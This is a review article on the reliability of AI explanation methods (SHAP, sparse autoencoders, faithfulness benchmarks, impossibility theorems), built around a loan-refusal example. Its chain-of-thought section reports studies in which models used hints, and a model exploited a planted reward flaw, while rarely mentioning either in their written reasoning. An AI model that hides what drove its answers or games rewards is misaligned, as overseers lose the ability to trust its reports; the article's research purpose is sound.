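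Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements between methods to five design choices, though not every method involves all five: what it means for an input to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the range of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through the network. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct until someone has specified which properties the scores should have.

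Even two results labelled "SHAP" can differ in this way. Imagine a model that gives applicants with high incomes a score of 1 and all others 0, and ignores postcodes. Half the applicants have high incomes, and it happens that they all live in one district and the others all live elsewhere. A high-income applicant scores 1 against an average of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between income and postcode. When a feature is missing, a library can fill it in from any applicant at random, or only from applicants who match the features that are present:

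| Feature | Filled in from any applicant | Filled in from matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.25 |

Both columns contain correct Shapley values. The first shows which features enter the model's calculation. In the second, postcode gets half the credit because anyone who knows it can predict the score. A developer looking for a bug probably wants the first, and someone investigating whether the bank disadvantages a district may want the second. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two versions are certain to agree only if the features are statistically independent, which is rare in real data.

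### Equally good models with different reasons

Now suppose the bank trains a second model that learns to use postcode instead of income but gives each of these applicants the same score as the first. No accuracy test on these applicants can distinguish the models. A faithful explanation would attribute the first model's scores to income and the second's to postcode.

Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that models in such a set often have conflicting attribution scores. The two ventilator networks that gave different weight to age and gender are a small example.

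Random variation in training is enough to produce such differences. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a small language model for each of several classification tasks. The copies differed only in the random seed, which controls things like the order of the training examples. They kept the copies with similar accuracy and explained only texts that all the kept copies classified the same way. The explanation method was deterministic, so any variation in the explanations came from the models.

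In the easiest task, one class of sentences contained "John" and the other "James", and the explanations hardly varied between copies. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Attribution methods can't highlight an absent word, and for sentences in that class, the correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others fell to around 0.7. Among realistic tasks, explanations were more stable for distinguishing astrophysics from mathematics abstracts than for distinguishing news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because single words often identify a scientific subject, whereas recognising opinion takes more understanding of how words relate.

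Conflicting scores suggest that two models work differently, but *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns against treating them as conclusive evidence. Equally good models also don't always produce conflicting scores. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the different credit models mostly agreed on the important factors, and the larger disagreement was between SHAP and LIME.

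### Features that depend on the random seed

A sparse autoencoder must itself be trained, so chance can change its explanation of the same language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best match in the other and counted it as shared if both the encoder and decoder patterns were similar enough. In Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was larger.

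Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in a single autoencoder therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because another seed might have produced such a feature.

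Autoencoders trained with a penalty on active features agreed more than top-k autoencoders did, and larger autoencoders agreed less than smaller ones.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders trained on more data find more of the same features. The researchers trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and matched their features to those of a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features matched with 5 million tokens of training data, compared with 29% with 50 million. Yet even the smallest run reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that someone else would find the same features.

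Two sets of features can differ greatly and still work equally well. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the unstable features lie in regions of activation space that recur from run to run. On this account, the autoencoders find the same region but draw different axes through it. On a map, a point 3 km east and 4 km north of a town is also 5 km away along a single tilted axis. Similarly, one autoencoder might describe an activation with two features of strengths 3 and 4, and another with one feature of strength 5. Both descriptions are exact, but they would get different labels. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so the instability is less worrying for someone who wants only the main features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up activations rather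 than a list of the features the model truly uses.

### What a shared library can settle

If both of Bob's consultants use the same code, differences between implementations disappear. If the library also saves every setting with the result, including the baseline, the random seed and the software versions, the consultants can check whether they ran the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey propose a similar ten-item checklist for reporting attributions.

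However, shared code can make errors harder to detect. Peter and colleagues found the conflict over integrated gradients only because two independent versions existed. If everyone had used one faulty version, all the results would have agreed. Standardisation therefore makes agreement between users weaker evidence that an explanation is right, unless someone tests the code against known answers.

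Fixing the random seed has a similar drawback, since it makes a result repeatable but no less arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Everyone who downloads one of them sees the same features, including those that a different seed would not have produced. A library could instead repeat the analysis with several seeds and mark the parts of the explanation that change, though this would take more computation.

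The two columns of Shapley values disagree because they measure different things, so no library can remove the disagreement. A library can label each column with what it measures, and the user then has to decide which one matters. If the consultants examined different copies of the model, better explanation software won't help either. The bank has to establish which copy produced Bob's refusal, because even a faithful explanation of the other copy would not explain it.

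## How can one test whether an explanation is true to the model?

Bob's two consultants may agree and still both be wrong. Checking their explanation would mean comparing it with the true one, but people normally use a library because they don't know how the network reached its score. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) calls this lack of a ground truth a central problem in evaluating explanations. Researchers instead measure properties that a true explanation should have.

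*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported the method only with examples that looked convincing. How an explanation looks is a poor test because an odd one has two possible causes. If the library gives Bob's postcode as the reason for a decision, the library may be wrong, or the bank's model may really be using postcodes.

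### Deleting the important words

If an attribution is right, removing the highest-scoring words should change the output the most. A deletion test removes words from most to least important and records the model's score after each step. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the words back in the same order. The usual summary is the average score over all steps, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

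Suppose, for example, that a user wants to know which words made the invented model score "not very good" as critical, at −0.2, and reverses the score's sign so that a higher number means harsher criticism. Occlusion then ranks the words in the order "not", "good", "very", while Shapley values rank them "not", "very", "good".

| Words removed or added | Deletion, occlusion order | Deletion, Shapley order | Insertion, occlusion order | Insertion, Shapley order |
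|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.275 | 0.175 | 0.1 |

The Shapley ranking scores better on the deletion test and the occlusion ranking scores better on the insertion test, although the model is the same and all its outputs are known. This happens because "good" strengthens the criticism when "not" is present and weakens it when "not" is absent. Deletion removes "not" first, so it measures the effect of the other two words without it, while insertion adds "not" first and measures their effect with it. A claim that one method is "more faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

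Deleting words from real text creates a further problem. A few deletions may reduce a film review to "the was by far", which is unlike the text the model learned from. If the score then collapses, the deleted words may have mattered, or the remaining text may just be gibberish.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that deleting tokens completely measures faithfulness inaccurately, and the library it describes instead blanks out a random part of each token's embedding. One measure blanks out more of the important tokens, which should change the prediction a lot if the explanation is faithful. The other keeps more of the important tokens, which should change it only a little. This method removes less of the input, but the model wasn't trained on partly erased embeddings either. Retraining it on texts with gaps would make the gaps familiar, but the result would then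 apply to the retrained model and not to the one that refused Bob.

Deletion tests also favour methods that resemble them. A test that fills the gaps the same way occlusion does is partly checking occlusion against itself. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which the filler and the order of removal changed the results of faithfulness tests. They warn that a developer can adjust such settings until the preferred method wins. A good result is still decent evidence that the highlighted words affect the output, but it doesn't show how the model combined them.

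### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a model learned should change if someone destroys what the model learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones. Some attribution methods still produced heat maps that looked plausible. Nauta and colleagues recount that these maps could closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the classifier. A person who sees a dog's outline in the map may easily conclude that the classifier recognised the dog.

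*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in newer methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis checked many spots in the brain without correcting for chance matches, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could tell praise from criticism better than chance. A random network still transforms a given word in a consistent way, so "awful" probably produced a pattern that the probe could learn. The probe's success showed that the information was present in the activations, but not whether the network used it.

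Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of features from texts that activated them, then scored each label by how well it helped a language model recognise which words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a fresh random embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation.

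The labels on the random networks were not false. They described simple features, many of which responded to a single word. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If a share $p_i$ of a feature's activation falls on token $i$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models it tended to stay low. An auditor may therefore learn nothing about what the model learned from a label such as "responds to the word Tuesday", even if the label is accurate.

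In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder's patterns fixed at random values, and the second kept the encoder fixed at random values. The third let the decoder's patterns change, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points.

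| Measure | Fully trained | Patterns near random start | Patterns fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | | |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different autoencoder designs and settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The most striking result is in the third row, where a single feature from a set with random patterns detected concepts as well as one from a trained set. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since an autoencoder with over 70,000 will contain some that match a given concept by chance.

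The "near random start" column is less damning than it looks, because the rule allowed each pattern to turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves considerable room to learn. Reconstruction and editing were clearly worse when the patterns or the encoder were completely fixed. The experiment therefore discredits label accuracy and single-feature detection as proof of learning more than it discredits editing as proof. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

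Passing a randomisation test proves little, because a program that ignored the model and returned random scores would pass Adebayo's test, since its output would change every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends milder controls, such as randomising a few layers or using a half-trained copy of the model, which can narrow down where a result comes from. It warns that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and comparing it with a random network can't distinguish between them.

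### Planting the answer

The missing ground truth is less of a problem if researchers build the model themselves. For example, a programmer can write a tiny network that answers "positive" exactly when a text contains the word "good". Any attribution that scores another word higher is then wrong. Poché and colleagues run such checks on hand-built models to verify Interpreto's explanations. These checks could also help show which of two libraries is wrong when their integrated gradients disagree.

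For sparse autoencoders, researchers instead use artificial data built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 patterns from a known list of 3,200. They configured the autoencoders with the total number of patterns and the number to expect in each activation. In the easier version, where all the patterns were equally common, three of the four designs reconstructed around two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the patterns; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, a top-k autoencoder, found 99.9% of the patterns.

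In the harder version, some patterns were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but the top-k autoencoder found only 43% of the patterns and the others 7–9%. They found almost only the most frequent patterns, whereas an auditor may be looking for something a model does rarely.

These tests are limited because real features, unlike the artificial ones, are not independent of one another. They also assume that activations are sums of a few patterns from a long list. If the recent findings about readable neurons hold up, that assumption may describe real models less well than researchers thought.

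For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one model to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" using a circuit they had chosen. A method under test ranks all the connections in the network. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score 0.5.

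The best method, which approximates activation patching with a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Exact patching, one connection at a time, scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They add that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing several together, a weakness occlusion also has with words. Without a planted circuit, most people would probably have judged the approximation against exact patching.

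The benchmark's other four models are ordinary ones, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody knows their true circuits. Here the test keeps a proposed circuit running normally and replaces everything else with activations from an altered prompt. Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

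where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. If $m$ is 5 for the full network, −3 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact, then $f$ is 6/8, or 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures how far $f$ lies from 1 on average. Lower is better.

On the Mary and John sentences, the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On difficult school science questions, the best score for Llama was 0.18. These results are successes, but they show only that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues' two circuits shared just three connections but matched their model about equally well, so a good score doesn't prove that the model uses that circuit.

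The second half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular intermediate step in a calculation. To add 17 and 25, people carry a one, and a language model might do the same. The test takes the part of an activation that supposedly holds the carry and replaces it with its value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the method found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

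A supervised method, which learns its features from the hypothesis about the steps, generally did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual numbers in the raw activation. For example, one step in answering a multiple-choice question is to work out the position of the right answer. For this step in Gemma 2 2B, the supervised method's edits had the predicted effect 77% of the time on average, compared with 63% for raw numbers and 51% for autoencoder features.

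No method did well at finding the carry. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not carry ones at all, so a low score can result from a bad method or a false hypothesis. Later entrants improved on the original results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the best gains in finding circuits came from combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

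### Testing the tests

The most widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, *SAEBench*, relies mainly on indirect measures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One tests whether a model can be edited to place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Another uses a classifier that researchers have deliberately biased, for instance by training it to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated. It tests whether removing a few features linked to gender eliminates the bias.

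The main finding was that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the measures into one score, because users care about different things.

David Chanin, who helped build the benchmark, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, so he could construct a perfect autoencoder by hand. The bias-removal measure ranked this autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. At some settings, better autoencoders tended to score worse on this measure.

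Another measure checks whether removing the features for one profession damages only the classifier for that profession. On real activations, when the test removed 50 or more features, an autoencoder's scores fell as training went on, which would suggest that training made it worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

The other measures were sounder but often too noisy to detect the small improvements developers look for. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, each trained with three random seeds, a different autoencoder scored best for each seed on several measures. The most reliable measure tests how well a few features can identify a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the original version's five. It still did not reliably distinguish variants of one design.

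### Comparing features with simpler tools

Another way to judge features is to use them for a practical task and see whether something simpler works better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, did this for steering. According to Chanin, it found that steering a model with autoencoder features worked less well than asking for the behaviour in the prompt. Steering with these features also worked less well than a much older method, which averages the activations on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the difference to the model's activations.

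At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less compute. In 2025 the team announced that it was giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority for the time being, though the company released the large Gemma Scope 2 collection later that year. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports similar results from a search for difficult conditions where autoencoders might have an advantage. The autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods in conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels.

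All of these comparisons use concepts that people had already identified and could illustrate with examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, so unlike a probe, it might find concepts nobody was looking for. The comparisons also measure usefulness more directly than faithfulness, since a probe can detect harmful intent from information that the model does not use. Still, the AxBench result is some evidence that autoencoder features are not the units a model computes with, because one would expect such units to steer it well.

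### The model's own account

Most people who use large language models see the model's own account of its reasoning rather than attribution scores or features. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought, which read like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

The standard way to test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful account should mention it. If the hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of those cases, the model scores 25%. The test relies on researchers knowing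 one true cause of the output, though they don't know the rest.

In an early test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models often followed this pattern to a wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the pattern.

Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Anthropic also trained a model in settings where a planted flaw rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on over 99% of prompts, but in most settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

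Both models date from early 2025, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. The hints were also easy to use. A model can copy an answer from the metadata without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is little evidence of how it handles problems that need many steps.

There is reason to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal more on harder problems, because everything a model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. If a calculation is too long for a single pass through the layers, the written steps have to carry part of it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, replied with this argument in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR repeated the experiment with hints that took some work to decode, and found that the models usually decoded them in their written reasoning.

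A researcher can also intervene on the model's written reasoning, much as with activations, for example by inserting an arithmetic mistake into the third step. If the final answer changes to match the mistake, that step affected the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that step.

A chain of thought can therefore suggest what influenced an answer, but it can't rule an influence out. If a claims-handling agent writes that it will withhold payment because a date looks wrong, an investigator has a good lead and can check the date. But the investigator can't conclude that the claimant's nationality played no part just because the text doesn't mention it. Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words, which leaves no written reasoning to examine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2026 which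 found that these hidden steps often did not cause the answers that researchers had used them to explain.

### Which tests the libraries include

| Library | Measures of explanation quality |
|---|---|
| Captum | Infidelity and sensitivity |
| Interpreto | Insertion and deletion for attributions; seven measures for features, including reconstruction error, sparsity and stability |
| EvalxNLP | Four measures of faithfulness, three of plausibility and two of complexity |
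| Quantus | Six families of measures, including faithfulness, robustness and randomisation |

Captum's infidelity measure makes random changes to an input and checks whether the attribution scores predict how much the output changes. Its sensitivity measure checks how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input would get a perfect sensitivity score, so the two measures should be used together.

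Quantus is a library devoted to evaluating explanations, and the only one of the four with randomisation tests like Adebayo's. But its developers aimed it mainly at image classifiers, and Dhaini and colleagues note that it has no measures designed for text.

EvalxNLP fills that gap for text classifiers but doesn't cover text generation. Its plausibility measures compare an explanation with the words that people marked as important. The explanations that exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" would have scored badly on these measures. In a trial on film reviews, Dhaini and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, a gradient method, was the most faithful overall, while integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations and SHAP the most plausible. A user who picked a method by its plausibility scores would not have chosen the one that looked most faithful. The library can also use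 a language model to put the scores into words. Dhaini and colleagues deliberately don't use that model to explain the classifier's decisions itself, because its explanations might be unfaithful.

Captum, Interpreto and EvalxNLP offer users neither a randomisation test nor a model with a planted answer. Interpreto's hand-built models are useful for checking the library's code, but a bank can't use them to check whether an explanation of its own model is right. Users can run a randomisation test themselves by loading the same architecture with random weights and repeating the explanation. This adds a few seconds for an attribution, but for a sparse autoencoder it means training a second one, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each of theirs.

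## What can an explanation of a single output reveal about a complex model?

Suppose a bank refuses Bob a loan, and a faithful explanation shows that the model's score rises with income at his income of £30,000. Bob wants to know whether earning £2,000 more would get him the loan, and whether the bank would also refuse other people like him. The explanation may not answer either question, because both concern inputs other than his own, and a statement can be true of the model at Bob's exact input but false everywhere else.

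In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture that only simple models have a useful explanation for every output. They prove a first version of this for four common types of explanation.

### Ruling out models

Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as evidence about which model the bank is using. The refusal rules out every model that would have accepted Bob, and the explanation rules out every remaining model that would have led to a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the models left form a less complex set than before.

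They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels, a quantity known as Rademacher complexity. Take $n$ cases and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set $\mathcal{F}$ whose outputs match the labels best, and average its score over all possible tosses:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \text{average over all tosses of}\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{c_1\,g(x_1) + \dots + c_n\,g(x_n)}{n}$$

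Here $c_i$ is the label of case $x_i$, and the outputs $g(x_i)$ lie between −1 and 1. A set of models that can match any labels scores 1, while a single model scores 0 because its matches and mismatches with the coin-flip labels cancel out on average.

For example, the bank could make four combinations of decisions about two other applicants, Ann and Carl. Suppose that 1,000 possible models produce each combination, and that an explanation of Bob's refusal rules out 900 of each 1,000. All four combinations remain possible, so the complexity is still 1, and Bob knows no more than before about how the bank treats Ann and Carl. If the explanation instead rules out every model that treats Ann and Carl differently from each other, the complexity falls to 0.5 and the explanation is informative.

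An explanation can be faithful without adding any information. For example, one that merely repeats a refusal is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing beyond what the refusal already did.

### How much a slope reveals

Let $x$ be the change in one of the model's inputs, and suppose that at $x = 0$ the output is 0.3 and the gradient is 2. It is tempting to conclude that at $x = 0.1$ the output will be about 0.5. But the function

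$$f(x) = 0.3 - 3x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$$

also has a value of 0.3 and a slope of 2 at zero, and its value at 0.1 is about 0. The sine term is a ripple only 0.001 high, but it is so steep at zero that it hides the downward trend.

The same trick works for any smooth function. We can keep the curve unchanged in a tiny neighbourhood of the point and redraw it elsewhere to pass through any other values we choose. The functions that share Bob's output and gradient can therefore fit random labels just as well as those that share only his output. Günther and colleagues conclude that a gradient is uninformative if all we know about a model is that it is differentiable.

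An assumption about curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, can rescue the gradient. If the curvature is never more than $\beta$, then after a step of size $h$

$$\bigl|f(x+h) - f(x) - h f'(x)\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2$$

With a curvature of at most 1, a step of 0.1 must lead to 0.5, give or take 0.005. This limit rules out the rippled function, whose curvature reaches 25,000. A step of 1 leads to 2.3, give or take 0.5, so the prediction gets less precise with distance. If the limit on curvature is 100 instead of 1, even a step of 0.1 could lead anywhere between 0 and 1.

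Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative if both the slope and the curvature have known limits. A limit on the slope alone is not enough, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to Bob's input. They don't say how low the limit on curvature has to be for the explanation to be useful in practice.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP uses the model's outputs over a much wider range of inputs than a gradient does, but many different models can still have the same SHAP scores because it compresses those outputs heavily. For ten features, it reduces 1,023 averages to ten scores.

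Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether income is above £25,000. The proof relies on features that vary continuously, so that almost no two applicants have exactly the same income. An applicant's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that applicant's. A deep enough tree can therefore treat any list of other applicants in any way without changing those scores.

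The result holds even for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, where SHAP recovers every contribution correctly. Bob may learn that his income of £30,000 contributed −0.4, but if the contribution can change abruptly at any income, he learns nothing about what £30,100 would contribute.

An anchor is a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision, such as "income below £35,000 and at least two late payments". Its precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that get that decision. A counterfactual is a changed version of Bob's application that the bank would accept.

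| Explanation | Uninformative about | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Slope and curvature have known limits |
| SHAP scores | Decision trees of unlimited depth | The depth of the tree has a known limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of unlimited depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | Decision trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions | The depth has a known limit, or the output can change only at a limited rate and the user also gets the counterfactual's score |
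| Nearest possible counterfactual | | Always, for the types of model above |

The nearest counterfactual is powerful because it guarantees that the bank would refuse every application closer to Bob's. But in practice, libraries usually search for a nearby application that succeeds, without proving that it is the nearest.

"Uninformative" is a harsh word for some of these results. If a rule has a precision of 99%, a randomly chosen applicant it covers has a 99% chance of refusal, which is useful to know. Günther and colleagues still count the rule as uninformative about deep trees because, for any finite list of applicants it covers, the rule could have the same precision on a tree that approves all of them. Under their definition, an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty.

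Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation ought to reveal something about other inputs, because practical methods calculate it by probing the model on those inputs. This is their reply to the objection that a local explanation is only supposed to explain Bob's refusal. The reply is convincing in Bob's case, because he can't change his past application and needs to know what would happen to a different one.

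### When attribution is no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two questions that people often use attribution scores to answer. The first is whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, which Bob needs to know to decide what to change. The second is whether a small change in the feature affects the output at all. A hospital might ask this about an X-ray watermark, which its model should ignore.

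The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their inventors present as advantages.

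Suppose two bank models use only income. Both give 20 points to an applicant with no income and 50 points to Bob, who earns £30,000. With a baseline of no income, any complete method must give Bob's income a score of +30 in both models. But in one model the points keep rising above £30,000, while in the other they peak at £28,000 and then fall. The right advice to Bob would therefore be opposite in the two models, despite the identical score.

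Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any local behaviour one wants to distinguish, provided that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can be, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question. For any rule that reads the answer off the score,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of finding it absent when it is absent, each for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. A plain gradient can be used to answer these questions for small enough changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

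Real models may be easier to explain than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, though the networks were small and none of them processed text.

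### Asking the model directly

To find out whether £2,000 more would get Bob the loan, the bank can change that one number and run the model again. This takes a single query and gives an exact answer.

Broader questions take more queries. To test whether a feature matters anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, one can try $n$ random values and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, the chance of detecting an effect is at least

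$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the test never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also needs the limit $L$, without which the model could have a narrow spike that every query missed.

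LIME and Kernel SHAP also need a minimum number of queries, even when a simple explanation exists. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat each masked query as a noisy message about which features matter. There are about 75 million ways to choose five important words out of 100, so identifying the right five takes about 26 bits of information. If each query supplies at most 0.1 bits, no method can identify them reliably with fewer than about 260 queries. With 1,000 words, the minimum rises to about 430. Karakaya and Ercetin found that the standard regressions can fail even with enough queries for an ideal method to succeed.

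Bob can't run the bank's model, but he could compare his letter with those of other applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who see only decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. To test Bob's explanation, an auditor needs other applicants in the region where it is supposed to hold. If that region spans half the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features, it contains about one applicant in a million. The paper concludes that in many cases users could not realistically pool enough data to guarantee that the explanations are sound.

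### Certifying an explanation over a region

Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative because they describe a region instead of a point. Günther and colleagues propose doing the same for gradients. The bank could certify that within a distance of 0.2 from Bob's input, the slope changes at a rate of at most 1. The step of 0.1 would then lead to 0.5 ± 0.005, however the model behaves outside that region.

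Evidence for such a certificate can come from exact reasoning about the model or from querying it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) surveys tools that use exact reasoning to prove properties of explanations, mainly for collections of decision trees and for neural networks. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) write in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* that these methods need access to the model's internals and are hard to scale. Their method only queries the model. It draws a box around the input, samples points inside it and checks whether the explanation predicts the model's output well enough at each one. If every point passes, the method tries a larger box, and if one fails, a smaller one.

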